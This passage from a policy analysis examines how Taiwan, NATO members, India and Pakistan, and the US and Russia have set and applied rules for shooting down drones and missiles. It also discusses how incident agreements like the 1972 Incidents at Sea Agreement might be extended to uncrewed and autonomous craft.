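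The episode also provides limited evidence about governments because the operators appear to have been civilians, and Beijing lost nothing when Taiwan shot down a hobbyist's drone. However, ISW could not resolve conflicting reports that the military had flown some of the drones.

Chinese pressure did grow at sea, but Taiwan's drone rules probably did not shift it there. AMTI, a maritime research programme at CSIS, counted 2,012 entries by Chinese coastguard ships into the waters around Kinmen and Matsu. The number fell to its lowest in June 2022, before the drone wave, then recovered in 2023 and peaked in March 2024. The peak came after two Chinese fishermen died in February 2024 while fleeing a Taiwanese patrol, and China publicly promised more patrols in response.

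Chinese pressure on Taiwan has continued to rise since the Pratas incident. In June 2026 Taiwan accused a Chinese coastguard ship and a survey ship of carrying out their first coordinated operation near the island (Blanchard 2026, *Chinese research vessel approaches Pratas Islands*). In July Taiwan's coastguard counted a record 244 sightings of Chinese government vessels around Taiwan (Lendon 2026, *Chinese government ships spotted in record numbers off Taiwan in July*).

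Chinese military aircraft used to respect the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, but now ignore it. *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, counted 3,003 flights across it or into nearby areas south-west and east of Taiwan in the first nine months of 2025. A helicopter crossed in July 2026, apparently for the first time, according to Focus Taiwan's *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (2026). By contrast, there has been one disclosed military violation of the 12-nautical-mile line, to which Chiu had attached a threat. This is not good evidence that his statement deterred China, because Chinese military aircraft had not been crossing that line before October 2022. The statement may only have forbidden something China was already avoiding.

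### Steps and the commitment trap

Under Chiu's first wording, a drone's entry counted as a first strike, so on 17 January Taiwan would have had to choose between starting a war and ignoring what it had declared a first strike. Under the stepwise version, warnings came first, and the drone left after them. Taiwan never reached the point at which it had promised to shoot, so it could hold fire without openly breaking its word.

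A drawback of this kind of procedure is that the intruder is fairly safe during the warning period. A drone flying at 700 km/h covers the 22 km from the edge of the airspace to the coast in under two minutes. China could repeat the four-minute visit every week and stay within the published procedure by leaving after the radio call each time. Under Taiwan's procedure, earlier visits do not count, although a government can reserve the right to add small incidents together, as NATO's cyber policy shows.

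The steps also depend on somebody paying attention. A flare works on a hobbyist watching through a camera, but an autonomous drone may be unable to recognise one, and a drone that has lost its control link can't obey even if its owner wants it to. Soldiers would go through the sequence as if these drones were defiant, and shoot them down. This is tolerable because nobody is aboard, which is also why Onodera's worry about warnings was manageable. The procedure does not require Taiwan to find out whether the owner meant the drone to come, and if the soldiers make a mistake, the owner loses a machine. The October 2025 safety check matters more for people on the ground, and for any crewed aircraft that soldiers might mistake for a drone.

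On Pratas, Taiwan can for now carry out its last step, shooting a drone down, only if the drone flies low enough to hit. The ministry confirmed this when it explained that the WZ-7 had been out of range, though China presumably already knew how high a Stinger can fly. Su suggested sending Pratas a longer-range missile, the Tien Chien 2N, and jammers that could cut the drones' satellite links.

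## NATO's eastern border: drone incursions in 2025 and 2026

Taiwan's defence minister could revise his threshold within a week because only one government had to agree. On NATO's eastern border, the country whose airspace an object enters sets some of the rules, and the 32-member alliance sets others. Russian attacks on Ukraine regularly send drones and missiles towards that border. Most of them fly a preloaded route with nobody steering, so they are closer to autonomous systems than a remotely piloted Predator is. Russia usually can't call them back, and the route may be the best evidence of what Russia intended.

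### Twenty-one drones in one night

On the night of 9 September 2025 Russia launched about 415 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, by Ukraine's count. Around 21 of the drones entered Poland, some of them from Belarus, and at least one came down more than 200 km inside the country. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down up to four. This was the first time since Russia's full-scale invasion that NATO aircraft had fired to defend allied airspace. Most of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia uses to exhaust Ukrainian air defences. Nobody was hurt, but a house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof. Polish newspapers later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house.

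Russia's defence ministry denied planning to hit any targets in Poland and offered to consult the Polish ministry. Belarus said electronic jamming had sent the drones off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. Poland's chief of the general staff confirmed the warning. The Polish government thought there were far too many drones for the incursion to be an accident, while Donald Trump suggested it could have been a mistake. The number of drones and how far they flew into Poland support the Polish view, though jamming over a border region can send many drones off course on the same night.

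Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member may request when it feels threatened. Two days after the incursion, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more aircraft and air defences to the eastern border.

### Tusk's two categories and Rutte's list

On 13 September a drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace while F-16s followed it. The pilots held fire because of the risk to people below. On 19 September three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew through Estonian airspace for 12 minutes. The same day, Russian fighters flew low over a Polish oil platform in the Baltic, outside Poland's territorial waters.

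On 22 September Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland would shoot down, without discussion, objects that violated its territory and flew over it. In less clear situations, such as the one at the oil platform, he said Poland would think twice before doing anything that could start a far more dangerous phase of the conflict. He added that he needed to be certain that all the allies would see things as Poland did.

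Tusk publicly separated the cases where Poland's response was clear from those where it was not. He defined the clear cases by a border, the kind of line that is hardest to dispute. He made the trigger and the response public, but did not explain who would give the order, how sure that person had to be about what the object was, or whether Poland would treat a crewed fighter the same way as a drone.

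His foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told the UN Security Council that day that if another missile or aircraft entered without permission, "deliberately or by mistake", and Poland shot it down, Russia should not come to the UN to complain. This is one of the few official statements that explicitly cover malfunctions. Like Taiwan's procedure, it avoids the problem of attribution.

The NATO allies, by contrast, declared on 23 September that they would respond "in the manner, timing, and domain of our choosing". The secretary general, Mark Rutte, explained that commanders decide in real time, case by case, whether to fire, based on the available intelligence about the intruder's intent, its weapons and the risk to forces, civilians and infrastructure. He did not say how much weight each consideration carries, and he included intent, which Sikorski had just ruled out as an excuse. Trump said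 yes when asked that day whether NATO countries should shoot down Russian aircraft that entered their airspace.

A Russian planner reading all this could conclude that Poland would fire at a drone over Polish soil, that NATO might, and that the American president approved, but could not tell what would happen to a fighter over Estonia. Lithuania's parliament clarified its country's position the same day by letting the army shoot down any drone that violated Lithuanian airspace. A drone has since been shot down over Lithuania.

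### From policing to defence

Baltic air policing began in 2004, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO without fighter aircraft of their own. Allies take turns patrolling with their jets, and for two decades their main task was to find and escort Russian military aircraft flying near the border. NATO describes both intercepting potentially hostile aircraft and helping airliners that have lost radio contact as part of air defence. Escorting is poorly suited to attack drones, which have no pilot on board to respond.

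Allies had discussed a change since at least October 2025. According to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2026), citing Politico, some allies complained that national caveats, the limits each member sets on how and where NATO may use its weapons, had produced a patchwork of rules. The proposal that went to the leaders would let NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, move equipment around the alliance and set its level of readiness without formal approval each time. It would also add ground-based missile defences to what had been a mission for fighters. Iranian ballistic missiles launched towards Turkey earlier in 2026 had made the question more urgent.

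NATO leaders agreed at their summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026 to turn Baltic air policing into air defence. According to Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying Reuters, the change lets fighter crews destroy drones and other airborne targets that pose a threat. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, explained that air policing was a peacetime mission and that the situation was no longer entirely peaceful. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, expected the change to bring more flexibility and a faster reaction.

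The leaders announced a change in authority but did not publish what makes an object a threat, which allies had dropped their caveats, or whether the new powers covered crewed aircraft. The most useful news for a rival was probably that fewer people now had to agree before a pilot could fire.

In practice, the threshold for shooting down drones had begun to shift before the July 2026 summit. Allied fighters had shot down two over the Baltic states by 12 June, so the summit partly gave formal approval to what pilots were already doing.

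### Shooting down a friend's drone

Both of those drones were Ukrainian. Ukraine attacks Russian ports and oil facilities near the Baltic with long-range drones, and some stray on the way. Allied fighters first shot one down over Estonia, then a second over Latvia.

Stray drones from a friendly country offer a rare chance to see how states apply a published rule when no hostility is involved. The allies fired at Ukrainian drones although they supported Ukraine's war effort and nobody thought Ukraine was attacking them. A drone full of explosives endangers the people below whoever owns it, so the decision to fire did not depend on knowing the owner. The owner did affect what the allies did next. They did not punish Ukraine, but they would almost certainly have reacted more strongly to a Russian drone on the same course.

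The missile strike in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, shows why the two decisions should stay separate. On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people there. Early news reports blamed Russia. Within a day, Poland and NATO had concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target, though Ukraine disputed this. If NATO had promised to retaliate automatically against Russia for any deaths on allied territory, it would have had to break that promise or punish a country that probably had not fired the missile.

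Jamming can involve another state in an incursion. If Russian jamming diverts a Ukrainian drone into Latvia, it is possible that neither Russia nor Ukraine intended to involve Latvia. Establishing who was responsible could take weeks. Latvia could apply a rule that authorises only the destruction of the drone before that is settled, whereas a rule that holds the owner responsible would hold Ukraine responsible even though Russia diverted the drone.

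Stray Ukrainian drones also make it harder to measure how Russia reacted to a NATO announcement, because a count of "airspace violations" in the Baltic that mixes Ukrainian and Russian drones cannot be used for that purpose.

### Romania fires for the first time

On 24 July 2026, sixteen days after the summit, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Romania. The Jerusalem Post's *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*, a Reuters report, notes that Romania had already recorded dozens of incursions without firing. Many came from Russian attacks on Ukrainian ports just across the Danube. In late May a drone had crashed into a block of flats in Galați and injured two people, the first time during the war that such a strike had caused injuries in a densely populated part of a NATO country.

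Romania's handling of the drone showed its working rule more clearly than any official statement had. Radar detected the drone at 9.30 a.m. about 20 km out over the Black Sea. Two Romanian F-16s and two Italian Eurofighters took off, and a Romanian pilot shot it down at about 11 a.m. near Padina, about 200 km to the west. The wreckage fell on a wheat field. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said the pilot could shoot without risk because the area was uninhabited. The army's chief of staff, General Gheorghiță Vlad, said the pilots thought the drone looked like a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses, but that Romania had not yet established its origin or purpose.

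Romania therefore fired without first establishing who had sent the drone, and where it was flying mattered more. Dan's comment was presumably meant to reassure Romanians, but it also revealed to Russia that a drone is less likely to be shot down over a town than over a field. Shooting at drones over towns is worse, as the damaged roof in Wyryki showed, and a Russian planner could have guessed that Romania would hold fire there anyway.

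Three things other than Ankara could each explain why the pilot fired in July 2026 and the pilots of September 2025 did not. Romania had passed its own law on shooting down drones in 2025, the injuries in Galați had made it politically harder to hold fire, and this drone crossed open farmland in daylight.

### An order for one object

Violations continued after the summit. On 12 August the allies' ambassadors met to discuss recent violations in Poland and Romania and expressed full solidarity with both countries (NATO, 2026). In mid-September the journalist Howard Altman (2026) reported in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* that NATO was putting a new air defence plan into effect.

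On 17 September Poland disclosed the most precise threshold in this sequence. As a fast object, apparently a jet-powered drone, approached from Ukraine, Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots to shoot it down if it crossed the border. Großwald's *Poland Issues Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for Jet Drone at Border* (2026) reports that the object hit the ground near Yahodyn in Ukraine, 4 km from the border.

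The pilots had authority to destroy the object if it crossed the border. They needed that authority in advance because a drone flying at 600 km/h covers 4 km in 24 seconds, which is too little time for a pilot to call headquarters and get an answer. The order applied to a single flight, and Poland did not make public whether it would give the same order for the next fast object.

The order could not have deterred Russia, which learned of it only afterwards. News of the order may have had some effect by showing that Polish commanders were prepared to delegate. The drone's falling short is not evidence either way, because a drone aimed at a target at the Yahodyn border crossing would also have come down on the Ukrainian side.

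### Three missiles on 20 November

Russia launched one of its largest attacks of the war in the early hours of 20 November 2026. Jagnieża (2026) reports in *Rockets and a drone. Several Russian objects entered Poland* that the Polish military tracked 11 objects that threatened to cross the border, and that three of them crossed it. They fell near Nowy Lipowiec, Rudnik nad Sanem and Mołodycz, in south-eastern Poland. Polish F-16s and Swedish Gripens were already in the air, and Poland had activated Patriot missile batteries near Rzeszów and Świdnik. Nobody was hurt.

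The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, first identified the objects as two missiles and a drone. The Greek aviation magazine Ptisi (2026) reported on 23 November that prosecutors had since found all three to be Kh-101 cruise missiles. A Kh-101 normally carries a warhead of about 400 kg, while a Gerbera decoy drone carries little or nothing. If Poland had published one response for drones and a harsher one for missiles, it would have applied the drone response to a missile for up to three days.

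Tusk had promised in 2025 to shoot down such objects without discussion, but no one shot down these three missiles. h.ua's *Три ракети Х-101 впали в Польщі* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, reports that a Swedish Gripen pilot had NATO's authorisation to destroy one of them but did not fire, because of the weather and because he could not identify the target. By then NATO had spent more than a year speeding up such decisions, and this one came in time. But the pilot still needed to know what he was shooting at, on a night when airliners or allied jets might have been nearby.

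This disclosure revealed a weakness in air defences to an adversary, as Taiwan did when it admitted that the drone over Pratas had flown too high for its missiles. Russia now knows that bad weather protects a cruise missile over Poland even when a pilot is cleared to fire. But if Poland had kept quiet, Russia might have concluded that the allies had been afraid to fire.

Tusk called the strikes "an intentional provocation", according to The Irish Times' *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War also judged them deliberate. NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026) reports the institute's view that Russia wanted to discourage support for Ukraine and to test NATO's response on a day when the Coalition of the Willing, a group of countries backing Ukraine, was holding exercises in Poland. One missile fell about 35 km from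 the exercises. The institute also warned that NATO risked raising its own threshold for responding.

The coincidence is weaker evidence of intent than it sounds, because the exercises ran from 9 to 22 November and any large attack in that fortnight would have overlapped with them. Cruise missiles also fly indirect routes to avoid air defences, and with this many in the air, a few could go wrong by accident. But three missiles came down in separate places, and YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026) reports that an armed Kh-101 had exploded in Poland four months earlier. Repeated incidents make a claim of malfunction less believable. Even if Russia didn't aim at Poland, it kept choosing routes that risked hitting Polish territory.

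The public response was modest and imposed no direct penalty on Russia. Rutte called the breach a "dangerous incident" and promised to defend every inch of Polish territory (NV, *Rutte promises NATO protection for Poland following Russian missile and drone incursions*, 2026). Poland asked for more forces, NATO moved its AWACS radar aircraft, and Grynkewich began to consider further deployments.

### Did the announcements reduce incursions?

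Nobody appears to publish a consistent count of drone incursions for the whole border, so the best available record is a list of reported events. The list is certainly incomplete, because some incursions went unnoticed or unannounced.

| Announcement | Reported before it | Reported after it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish and NATO statements, 22–23 September 2025 | One drone crashes in Poland in August; about 21 enter on 10 September; one enters Romania on 13 September | Two Russian military aircraft enter Lithuania for 18 seconds in October; two drones enter Romania on 25 November |
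| Ankara decision, 8 July 2026 | One drone hits flats in Galați in May; fighters shoot down two Ukrainian drones over Estonia and Latvia | One drone shot down over Romania on 24 July; a Kh-101 explodes in Poland at about the same time; further violations lead to the meeting of 12 August |
| Polish order, 17 September 2026 | As above | Three Kh-101s enter Poland on 20 November; a drone enters briefly on 24 November |

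Poland in 2025 offers the most favourable case for publishing a response. Around 21 drones entered the country on the night of 9–10 September, before Prime Minister Tusk's statement. No earlier night had come close to that number, and no later night that year did either. Values that follow an extreme one are nearly always lower, so the drop would have been likely even without the statement.

The objects reported in Poland after the two announcements of 2026 were heavier than the decoys of the year before, but this doesn't show that the announcements backfired, because launches, targets and detection also change. By Ukraine's figures, Russia sent about 6,300 long-range drones in July 2025 and about 4,100 in August, a drop that would reduce strays by itself. In July 2026 Vlad reported an increase in Russian attacks on Ukraine's Odesa region, which borders Romania, and attacks that close to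 the border are likely to send more drones across it. Eastern Sentry also brought more radars and aircraft, which find intruders that earlier patrols would have missed. To isolate the effect of an announcement, an analyst would need to know what share of the Russian drones flying near the border crossed it each month, with Ukrainian strays excluded.

There is also reason to expect little effect, because C, the loss that deterred A in the worked example, is close to zero here. Attack drones and cruise missiles fly one way, so Russia, unlike the hobbyists who flew drones over Kinmen, doesn't expect to get them back. It loses nothing more when one is shot down over Poland, unless it wanted the wreck to land in a particular place. The defender bears most of the cost, since an air-to-air missile can cost over a million dollars and a Gerbera about ten thousand.

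A published rule on shooting down drones can protect people on the ground, reassure voters and prevent a rival from claiming surprise. To change Russia's choices, the allies must also attach a penalty beyond the loss of the drones, and they have found that hardest to agree on.

### Firing above Ukraine

Five days after the missiles fell, Poland asked NATO to consider intercepting Russian missiles and drones while they were still over Ukraine. Poland and Ukraine had agreed in July 2024 to examine the idea, and Rutte's predecessor, Jens Stoltenberg, had opposed it for fear of drawing NATO into the war. On 30 November 2026 a drone struck Ukraine 7 km from the Polish border, and Poland tightened its air defences again.

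The version of the zone that h.ua describes would extend air defence 65 to 80 km into Ukraine. A Patriot battery has a range of roughly 65 km, so some of the interceptors could stay on Polish soil. The zone would give defenders an extra five to seven minutes against a cruise missile flying at 700 to 800 km/h, and more than twenty against a slow propeller drone. A pilot who could not identify his target on 20 November would have had more time to try, and debris would fall on Ukraine instead of Poland.

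The difficulty is deciding when to fire. Radar can record an object crossing a border, but an object 70 km inside Ukraine can be judged only by its heading, and cruise missiles change course. On 20 November Poland tracked 11 objects as threats, and three crossed the border. If it had fired on all 11 over Ukraine, eight of its targets would, on that night's evidence, never have entered Poland. Shooting them down would have helped Ukraine, because the proposed zone includes the city of Lviv. This is why some Ukrainians like the plan and why Russia could reasonably see it as NATO joining the defence of Ukraine.

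NATO's foreign ministers discussed Poland's plan for action in Ukrainian airspace in Brussels on 2 December. According to the commentator Teige (2026) in *Rubio and Rutte’s Unsettled Red Line*, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that a country under attack has a right to defend itself and that action in Ukrainian airspace would need coordination with Ukraine. Euronews' *Rubio stützt Polens Plan* (2026) presented this as support for Poland, though Rubio announced no joint decision. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, was open to considering the plan but insisted on international law and on NATO staying out of the war. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, called it legally complicated and preferred to strengthen defences on the allies' own side. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that Germany wanted NATO to concentrate on its own territory.

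Rutte had said the day before that the allies did not agree, and the meeting did not change that, according to Stan's *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Russische Raketen* (2026) also raises doubts about whether the allies have enough weapons and ammunition. They could not keep a public promise to intercept over Ukraine if they soon ran out of interceptors.

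Two days later Trump left the decision to Poland, as Euronews' *Trump says it's up to Poland whether to shoot down Russian missiles* (2026) reported. If Poland fired over Ukraine on its own authority and Russia struck the battery in return, the allies would have to choose whether to treat this as an attack on all of them. None has publicly committed to an answer. Benson describes a similar problem, in which a firm promise to an ally makes it more willing to take risks. Poland has permission to take the risk but no clear promise of support if it goes wrong, which probably makes it more cautious than Rubio's words alone would suggest.

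### What 32 governments can promise

Tsahkna called in Brussels for red lines that the allies uphold, arguing that Russia tests whatever they leave open. Experts and diplomats quoted in Euronews' *NATO's deterrence increasingly undermined by lack of response to Russian 'hybrid' attacks* (2026) think that weak responses encourage the Kremlin to take more risks. PBS News' *Senior NATO commander warns Putin is becoming more cavalier* (2026) carried a similar warning from Air Chief Marshal Sir John Stringer, while some European leaders feared that Moscow was planning bolder attacks to test the alliance's promise of collective defence. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, wanted a collective response that imposed greater consequences on Russia, which shooting down drones does not do.

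Rutte defended ambiguity on 2 December, saying that NATO deliberately keeps the threshold for Article 5, its collective defence clause, somewhat unclear, much as it does for cyber attacks. Ambiguity keeps Russia guessing, and it also suits an alliance whose members, such as Finland, Germany and Poland, face different dangers and have different laws. The treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked. If NATO published an automatic response and one government refused to carry it out, Russia would learn that the guarantee could fail. Przewodów shows that an automatic response could also hit the wrong country.

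The two sides are partly arguing about different promises, one to destroy intruders inside allied airspace and the other to punish Russia for sending them. Destroying an intruder requires no agreement about Russia's motives and risks little escalation when nobody is aboard, and Poland and Lithuania have already announced on their own that they will do it. Punishing Russia requires attribution, a judgement about intent and the consent of governments that disagree. Estonia's argument is strongest on destroying intruders, and Rutte's on punishing Russia. Ambiguity about whether a pilot will fire at a cruise missile over a Polish village is much harder to defend, and since Ankara the allies have mostly stopped defending it.

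Teige makes the strongest criticism of Rutte's position on punishment. He argues that ambiguity towards Russia is useful only if the allies have privately agreed how they will act, and the statements in Brussels suggested they had not. If they had agreed to stay silent, Moscow would have been unsure about all 32 governments. Instead, ministers individually told the press about their reservations, so Russia could see which governments were most likely to hesitate and why.

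## Agreed rules for incidents instead of one-sided threats

Poland and NATO wrote their statements about Russia's drones without Russia, but rivals can also agree beforehand how their forces should behave near each other and whom to call when something goes wrong. India and Pakistan had such agreements in 2022, as did the United States and Russia in 2023, but in both cases an incident occurred that the agreements did not cover.

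### A missile launched by mistake

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that steers itself after launch. Pakistan's air force detected it at 6.43 p.m. local time. By its account, the missile was heading for an Indian firing range when it turned north-west, crossed the border and flew about 124 km over Pakistan in less than four minutes. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50. It carried no warhead, damaged some property and hurt nobody.

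Pakistan's military made the incident public the next evening and asked India to explain. On the evening of 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and announced an inquiry. Pakistan wanted a joint inquiry instead. Its foreign ministry asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and why India had not informed Pakistan immediately. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers for departing from its procedures, which changed the official cause from a technical fault to human error. Pakistan rejected that explanation too.

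India and Pakistan had several agreements that came close to covering the accidental BrahMos launch. A 2005 agreement required them to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this was not a test. A 2007 agreement on accidents concerned nuclear weapons. A 1991 agreement required each side to investigate inadvertent airspace violations promptly and report the results, but it was written with aircraft in mind. The two armies also had a hotline, but Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed people, that India had not used it.

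The same report claimed that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. That is plausible, because a single missile without a warhead, landing far from any obvious target, made little sense as an attack. Relations were also fairly calm, since the two armies had renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier.

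Pakistan had thus largely worked out what had happened before India explained it, and the delay did no visible harm. The same delay could have done great harm in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days and India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If the accident had happened that week, Pakistan would have had no reason to think the launch was accidental, and an explanation two days later would have been useless.

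### A drone outside the definition

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the United States, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one hit its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost height after a sharp manoeuvre. It also complained that the Reaper had its transponder switched off and had entered an area Russia had closed because of the war.

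Shugart (2024) notes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fuel dumping and close passes would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement in 1972, and it still applied to Russia. It defines "aircraft" as *manned* military craft. The Russian pilots were flying such craft, but they owed a duty of caution only to ships and aircraft that met its definitions, and the Reaper did not.

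Neither government used force. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, and the next day the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone, as did their top generals. On 16 March the United States released video from the drone, which showed a fighter releasing fuel as it closed in and then, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller blade. Russia decorated the pilots. American drones kept flying over the Black Sea, reportedly farther south. No American had died, just as none had when Iran shot down the Global Hawk in 2019.

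The phone calls may have helped contain this incident, but they didn't change how Russian pilots treated drones. In July a flare from a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of another Reaper, over Syria.

### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement works

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with two different Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. The two navies then negotiated rules, which their governments signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The agreement has four main working parts:

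- **Manoeuvres.** Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt a formation. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots must approach with caution, and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
- **Signals.** Ships tell each other what they are about to do, using an agreed set of flags, lights and radio codes. Each side also broadcasts a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.
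- **Direct contact.** After a collision or other incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés in Washington and Moscow. The complaint need not become a public quarrel between governments.
- **Yearly review.** Officers from both navies meet each year to go through the incidents.

The agreement contains no threats and doesn't require either side to respond in any particular way if the other breaks a rule. It also sets no fixed distances between ships. The Soviet side wanted them, but the Americans resisted and later talks on the subject failed, so captains had to judge for themselves what "well clear" meant.

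A commonly cited American estimate is that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The timing is consistent with the agreement having helped. But relations were already improving in 1972, and the Soviet navy was acquiring a large ocean-going fleet that it didn't want damaged, so nobody can say how far incidents would have fallen without the agreement.

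The agreement's record in periods of high tension is better evidence. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Soviet ships in the Mediterranean broke the agreement by practising attacks on American aircraft carriers, but the two fleets did not collide or fire on each other. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, even though Washington cut many other contacts. Naval officers ran the meetings and kept them mostly out of the news, so neither side needed to impress the public.

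The agreement did not stop governments from deliberately creating dangerous encounters. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own and that the agreement arguably did not cover. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew within a few dozen metres of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, which American officials described as simulated attacks.

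### Extending the rules to machines

Three proposals would adapt this model. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in their 2021 CNAS paper, suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" mainly for the air and the sea. They draw on the 1972 agreement and on prize law, the rules by which European states once governed the capture of ships in wartime. An eighteenth-century captain was out of touch with his government for months, so prize law set out which ships he could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what he owed to a captured crew. An autonomous vehicle is similarly out of its owner's reach for a time.

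In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) argues that no protocols exist for when an autonomous system goes wrong. She says governments need a framework they can turn to after an accident, with ways out of a confrontation that neither side wants. She wants them to agree on it while the technology is still taking shape.

Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, looked for gaps in the existing rules. The United States and China have a 2014 memorandum on safe encounters, with a 2015 supplement on aircraft, and both accept the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The memorandum and the code appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum advises captains not to shine a laser at the other ship's personnel, but it has no guidance on blinding a machine's sensors or jamming its control link. The regulations for preventing collisions at sea also need revising, because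 they were written for vessels with a master aboard.

| | Existing rules for crewed craft | Proposals for uncrewed and autonomous craft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour | Stay clear, no simulated attacks, no lasers aimed at people | Shugart: cover interference with sensors, onboard systems and control links |
| Identification | Flags, hull markings, radio calls | CNAS: paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous a craft is. Shugart: standard signals that machines can send and receive |
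| Salvage | No boarding or salvage of the other side's military craft without explicit consent | Shugart: extend the agreements explicitly to uncrewed craft |
| Loss of control | Two red lights, one above the other, on a ship that cannot manoeuvre | Shugart: a way to announce that a machine is no longer under effective control |
| Sensitive areas | Advance warning of dangerous activity | CNAS: areas closed to autonomous systems. Shugart: areas, announced in a crisis, where uncrewed craft go unarmed |
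| After an incident | Naval attachés, yearly review | CNAS: military consultation, possibly a hotline. Kahn: an agreed accident protocol |

The salvage rule matters more for machines than for crewed ships, because a small drone is easy to pick up and has nobody aboard to object. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the crew of the American survey ship operating it was nearby and asking for it back. China said it had been protecting shipping, and returned the glider five days later. If the 2014 memorandum had plainly covered uncrewed craft, the Chinese crew would have needed American consent to take the glider.

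Governments could adopt some existing signals for loss of control. A ship that cannot steer shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. American air traffic rules reserve a transponder code, 7400, for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its control link. Military drones often fly with their transponders off, as Russia said the Reaper did, so an agreement would have to require the drone to switch its transponder on when the link fails.

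Shugart suggests that the United States could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing agreements to uncrewed craft, though he accepts that China might distrust rules it had not helped to write. As a middle course, both governments could make small amendments to those agreements. The most ambitious option would add new terms, including a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.

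### Publishing conduct instead of consequences

In the invented case of A's patrol boat, B could have announced that it would sink any boat within 500 metres. Under a conduct agreement, the distance could be the same, but A and B would each promise to program their own boats to stay 500 metres from the other's ships, show two red lights if they lose control, and report a loss of control to a duty officer at once.

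B doesn't have to convince A that it would carry out a threat, because the agreement contains none. If a boat with a broken rudder drifts to 400 metres, B can complain, tow it away or sink it without breaking its word, so the commitment trap mostly disappears. The rule also binds B's own boats, which makes it easier for A to accept without appearing to back down.

An agreed distance is also useful to an honest rival, unlike a secret threshold, because engineers can program it into a patrol boat. They couldn't program "well clear", the wording of the 1972 American-Soviet agreement, which worked because experienced officers on both sides had a similar idea of what it meant. An agreement for autonomous boats would therefore have to set the distances that the American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on, with a margin for navigation error.

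CNAS compares agreed rules for incidents to driving on the right. Each side gains by following the rule if the other does, so nobody has to enforce it. This is true for accidents, which neither side wants, but not when a rival gains from the danger itself. Against such a rival, a conduct rule only gives states a clearer standard to cite when they complain.

A government can publish both agreed rules and its own threats. B could agree to the 500-metre rule with A and still say what it will do if a boat attacks. The rule would also help deter attacks, because a boat that breaks it without showing red lights or calling the duty officer looks much more like an attacker.

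### Rivals that don't comply

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and the memorandum in 2014, but CNAS notes that air and naval incidents continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The number fell after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November and reopened military contacts. The written rules had not changed, so the improvement probably came from a political decision.

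Shugart's explanation is that China treats communication links as a reward for American behaviour it considers less hostile. He thinks it also deliberately raises the sense of risk to discourage American operations near its coast. Agreeing to make encounters safer would work against that aim. There is some Chinese interest, however. CNAS cites a 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, called for such measures on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

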